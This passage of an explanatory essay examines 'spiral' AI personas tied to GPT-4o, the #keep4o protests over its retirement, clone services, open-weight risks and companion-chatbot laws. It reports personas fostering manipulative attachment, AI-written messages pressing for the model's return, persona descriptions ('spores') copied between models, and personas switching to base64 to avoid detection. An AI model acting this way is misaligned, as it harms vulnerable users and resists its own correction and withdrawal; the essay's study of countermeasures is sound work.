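Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the persona appears unprompted in one conversation in 10,000 with model A and one in 100 million with model B. In ten million ordinary conversations, A produces it about 1,000 times and B probably never does. Suppose a user then pastes in a seed that is ten billion times more probable if the persona is speaking than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the persona rise to a million to one in A and a hundred to one in B, so it is almost certain to appear in both. Replacing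 A with B would therefore prevent nearly all the unprompted appearances but very few of those that follow a seed. Real seeds are less reliable. About half of those Lopez tried on ChatGPT after the move to GPT-5 produced the right sort of character.

GPT-4o's popularity could explain part of the pattern. It handled about 65 per cent of ChatGPT queries, according to an estimate Lopez cites, so most cases would have started with it even if every model were equally prone to them. But it had been the default since May 2024 and the surge came almost a year later, so something about the spring versions, or how people were using them, must have changed. Some cases also started with other models, including one user who seems to have used only DeepSeek.

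To move a persona to another model, users save a description of it, which Lopez calls a "spore". According to CivAI, people have moved spiral personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude this way. However, *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) reports that copying a conversation into a different model doesn't reliably bring back the same character. This would be expected if the text only provides evidence about who is speaking and the model's parameters fill in the rest. The same researchers got a closer match by fine-tuning the receiving models, including an open-weight one.

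### Three days in August

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. According to release notes quoted by Willison, old GPT-4o chats would switch to the nearest version of GPT-5 when reopened. Users protested, and on 10 August the company announced that GPT-4o would return. Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* quotes Gizmodo's description of the time in between as "a disastrous 72 hours".

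Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from those days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical ChatGPT user.

Few of these people talked about moving to another service. Lai argues that this is because they saw the companion as inseparable from the model. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai cites earlier research on a companion app called Soulmate, which found that when the app closed, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, which makes sense only if they thought a companion could be moved.

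Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found much the same in a larger study over a longer period, which collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the relationship and 28 per cent said nothing else was as good. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and hasn't finished checking the classifications.

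The protest may have been partly an effect of the persona. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who received quite a few messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". People who use a chatbot for all their writing would use it for complaints too, so these messages don't show that the model started the campaign. But they do show a practical problem with withdrawal, since the more attached people are to a persona, the more they pressure the company to bring it back.

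The removal still seems to have had an effect. Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining from August, and by March 2026 about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. GPT-4o was unavailable for only a few days, after which only paying subscribers could choose it. So if the removal caused the decline, changing the default may have been enough for many of these users. But online crazes also fade on their own, and OpenAI made other changes during the same months. *Persona self-replication experiment* attributes the end of the wave to retraining, then rerouting and finally the retirement of GPT-4o, and nobody has separated their effects.

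### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez uses, that was still about 190,000 people.

Some users disputed the percentage, as Madhyamam's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other legacy models from ChatGPT* reports. They argued that default settings and barriers to access affect which model people use. This is a fair objection to treating 0.1 per cent as a measure of how many people liked GPT-4o, since The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) confirms that it had returned only for paying subscribers. But the objection also shows how powerful defaults are. GPT-4o went from handling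 most of ChatGPT's queries to being the daily choice of one user in a thousand. (The two figures measure different things, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.)

OpenAI also tried to give people a reason to stay. It said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now select a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. By restoring part of what people missed, these settings could keep some of them on a service with filters and age checks, but could also recreate some of the attachment.

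Retiring GPT-4o hurt people who used it well. Lai quotes someone who called the model a partner in their creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. The #keep4o community surveyed 604 people and concluded that retirement would particularly harm people with disabilities. Because the campaign ran the survey itself, the respondents were probably the people who had benefited most, but some of the benefits may well be real.

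Advance notice could reduce these harms. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' warning, while in *Deprecations* OpenAI promises customers of its API (the service that lets other software use the models) at least six months for most models. Lai also suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These would make the loss easier to bear, but a file that preserves a companion for a grieving user is also a spore, which can be used to recreate the persona in another model. A provider that withdrew a persona because it was manipulative would have to decide which parts of it people could keep.

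### Rebuilding GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in the API after it was retired from ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) describes users setting up their own version that way. Thousands had joined r/4oforever, an invite-only Reddit community, according to Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye*. Another service, just4o.chat, had opened in November 2025 for users it called "refugees". It let them import their memories and select a "ChatGPT Clone" option, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI retires GPT 4o amid clone and dependency concerns*.

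These users may not have recovered the exact model they lost. GPT-4o changed several times while keeping its name, and the API offered both fixed versions and one called chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to match ChatGPT. Wu reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, four months before the March update that Lopez blames for the surge. Someone who rebuilds a companion on that fixed version has the same model family and their own saved memories, but probably not the version that first produced the persona.

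OpenAI's withdrawal was more complete than it looked, at least for the versions that caused the most concern. OpenAI could withdraw them so completely only because it had never published GPT-4o's parameters.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can remove it from its own website, but can't delete, retrain or add a filter to the copies that people have already downloaded. If such a model turned out to start manipulative relationships as readily as GPT-4o did, the developer could only publish a better version and hope that people switched.

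*Persona self-replication experiment* identifies three conditions that allowed OpenAI to suppress the spiral personas:

- OpenAI controlled GPT-4o's parameters and the computers it ran on.
- The company was willing to train its models against these personas.
- Other developers either trained against them too or at least didn't offer them a home.

An open-weight model removes the first condition, and hosting one for former GPT-4o users removes the third. Wu counted 976 posts from protesters calling for long-term preservation or independent use, including demands that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's parameters. If OpenAI had published them, it could not have stopped others from running the model.

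Public evidence suggests that few people have taken this route so far. In the discussion of *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on spiral personas, one participant notes that most users in these relationships don't know how to fine-tune an open model, or even build an interface to an API. This barrier is likely to shrink, because a company can do the technical work once and sell the result to everyone. Open-weight models can also be persuasive enough for the purpose, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with a small version of Llama.

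But many people who download an open-weight model will keep its default character, and good post-training still protects them. The developer does lose the chance to correct mistakes after release.

### Whether personas evolve

If withdrawal and retraining only removed the most obvious personas, subtler ones might take their place. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) makes predictions about this possibility. He compares spiral personas to parasites, but argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and that the persona is closer to a symptom. A sincere and friendly persona could therefore be part of a harmful pattern.

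Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads. One that needs its host to stay active for a long time does badly if it makes the host very ill. Likewise, a persona that depends on months of private conversation needs a user who can still function. A persona that spreads through manifestos, which developers may later include in training text, only needs the user to post them. From this Douglas derives four predictions:

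1. Different kinds of persona will develop for different routes, for example one for private relationships and another for recruiting on Reddit.
2. Useful habits, such as asking for continuity and campaigning for AI rights, will persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols will tend to change.
3. If companies suppress these personas, ones that are harder to detect will spread, perhaps within months.
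4. Cases will become either milder or more severe, with fewer in between.

Douglas says it will count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026. The evidence so far is thin and comes mostly from the spring, but it doesn't favour him. OpenAI used three countermeasures in turn, and the visible wave died down. A commenter on his essay argues that GPT-4o's disappearance seems to have ended new cases at scale. On this view, the cause was habits that training had given one model, rather than an idea that could survive by moving to other models.

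The early signs of evasion are also ambiguous. Lopez found two personas that had switched to base64, a standard text encoding that people can't easily read. But this was before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and characters in a story about secret AI communication might well write encoded messages too.

However, searches for spirals and alchemical symbols will miss personas that have stopped using them. A fairer test would be to search for the behaviour, such as accounts whose posts gradually turn into AI-written appeals on an AI's behalf, and compare the number before and after each countermeasure. Douglas also admits that selection would have had little time to work if the phenomenon stayed small. His third prediction is therefore unsupported for now, but nobody has properly tested it.

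Even if he is wrong about evolution, people can adapt personas deliberately. A user whose seed stops working can ask a chatbot to rewrite it, and a company that sells companions can keep testing personas until one gets past an app store's rules.

### Rules for companion products

When one company withdraws a companion, its users can move to another company's. A law can make that harder by applying to every provider in a market.

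China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing custom agents, which let people give a chatbot a character of their choice. Disabling them removes the easiest place to paste a spore, but people can still describe the same character in an ordinary chat. It also affects people who used custom agents for other purposes, such as language tutoring.

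California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, leaves companion chatbots on the market and regulates how they behave. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

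The break reminder targets very long sessions, which may not be where most attachment forms. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became attached through sessions of five to ten minutes, so a three-hour reminder would never have appeared. Telling people that the chatbot is an AI may not help much either, because people in the #keep4o movement knew that GPT-4o was one. These measures could still help, for instance by getting a teenager to go to bed, but they don't change the persona.

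Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that other users have created, went further. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Unlike a reminder, this removes the conversation in which a relationship would develop. It doesn't help adults, and it depends on recognising who is under 18.

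Systems for recognising minors make mistakes. Character.AI said it would use software to estimate users' ages, and OpenAI has introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in most markets. An adult misclassified as a child loses access until they can prove their age, while a child misclassified as an adult gets full access. A more attractive adult version also gives teenagers more reason to get round the check. They can also go to a service that doesn't check ages, including one that runs an open-weight model from another country.

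It is too early to say how much any of these rules reduces attachment or manipulation. Counting how many minors still use a banned feature wouldn't settle it, because some will have moved to other apps. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across services, ideally starting before a ban takes effect.

### When a leaky fix is good enough

Someone who wants a withdrawn persona badly enough can probably get something like it, but withdrawal still helps because most people never change the default, and they can't become attached to a character they never meet. This argument is strong for GPT-4o, the model that started spiral personas without being asked. Removing it couldn't undo existing attachments, but it could prevent new ones, which would have outnumbered the existing ones over several years.

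The argument is weaker if the people most at risk are also the ones who leave the default. OpenAI's own figures are uncomfortable here. Out of a million users, about 1,500 show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, by its estimate, and about 1,000 were still going out of their way to use GPT-4o. (The figures come from different months, and one is weekly while the other is daily, so this comparison is rough.)

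| If the 1,000 who chose GPT-4o were | Attached users among them | Attached users who stayed with the default |
|---|---|---|
| No more attached than anyone else | 1 or 2 | Nearly all 1,500 |
| Half of them attached | 500 | 1,000 |
| All attached | 1,000 | 500 |

In the first case, a better default reaches almost everyone who needs it. In the last, two thirds of the people at risk have already shown they will look for something other than the default. The #keep4o posts suggest that the truth isn't close to the first case, although their writers are not typical of the people who quietly picked GPT-4o from a menu.

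Choosing GPT-4o from a menu is also much easier than following it to another service. If 190,000 people a day were using it and only thousands joined r/4oforever, most of them probably made little effort to follow it, even allowing for those who moved without telling anyone. A provider can put people off with small obstacles, without making the persona impossible to find.

The people who do move may be worse off than before. A clone service doesn't have to copy ChatGPT's filters, age checks or training for conversations about suicide, and its customers are people who missed a particular companion. A provider could reduce this risk by giving more notice, offering a less intense successor and directing distressed users to human help. Researchers could check whether withdrawal protected users by asking a sample of former GPT-4o users every few months which chatbot they now talk to, how often,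 and whether they are seeing more of their friends.
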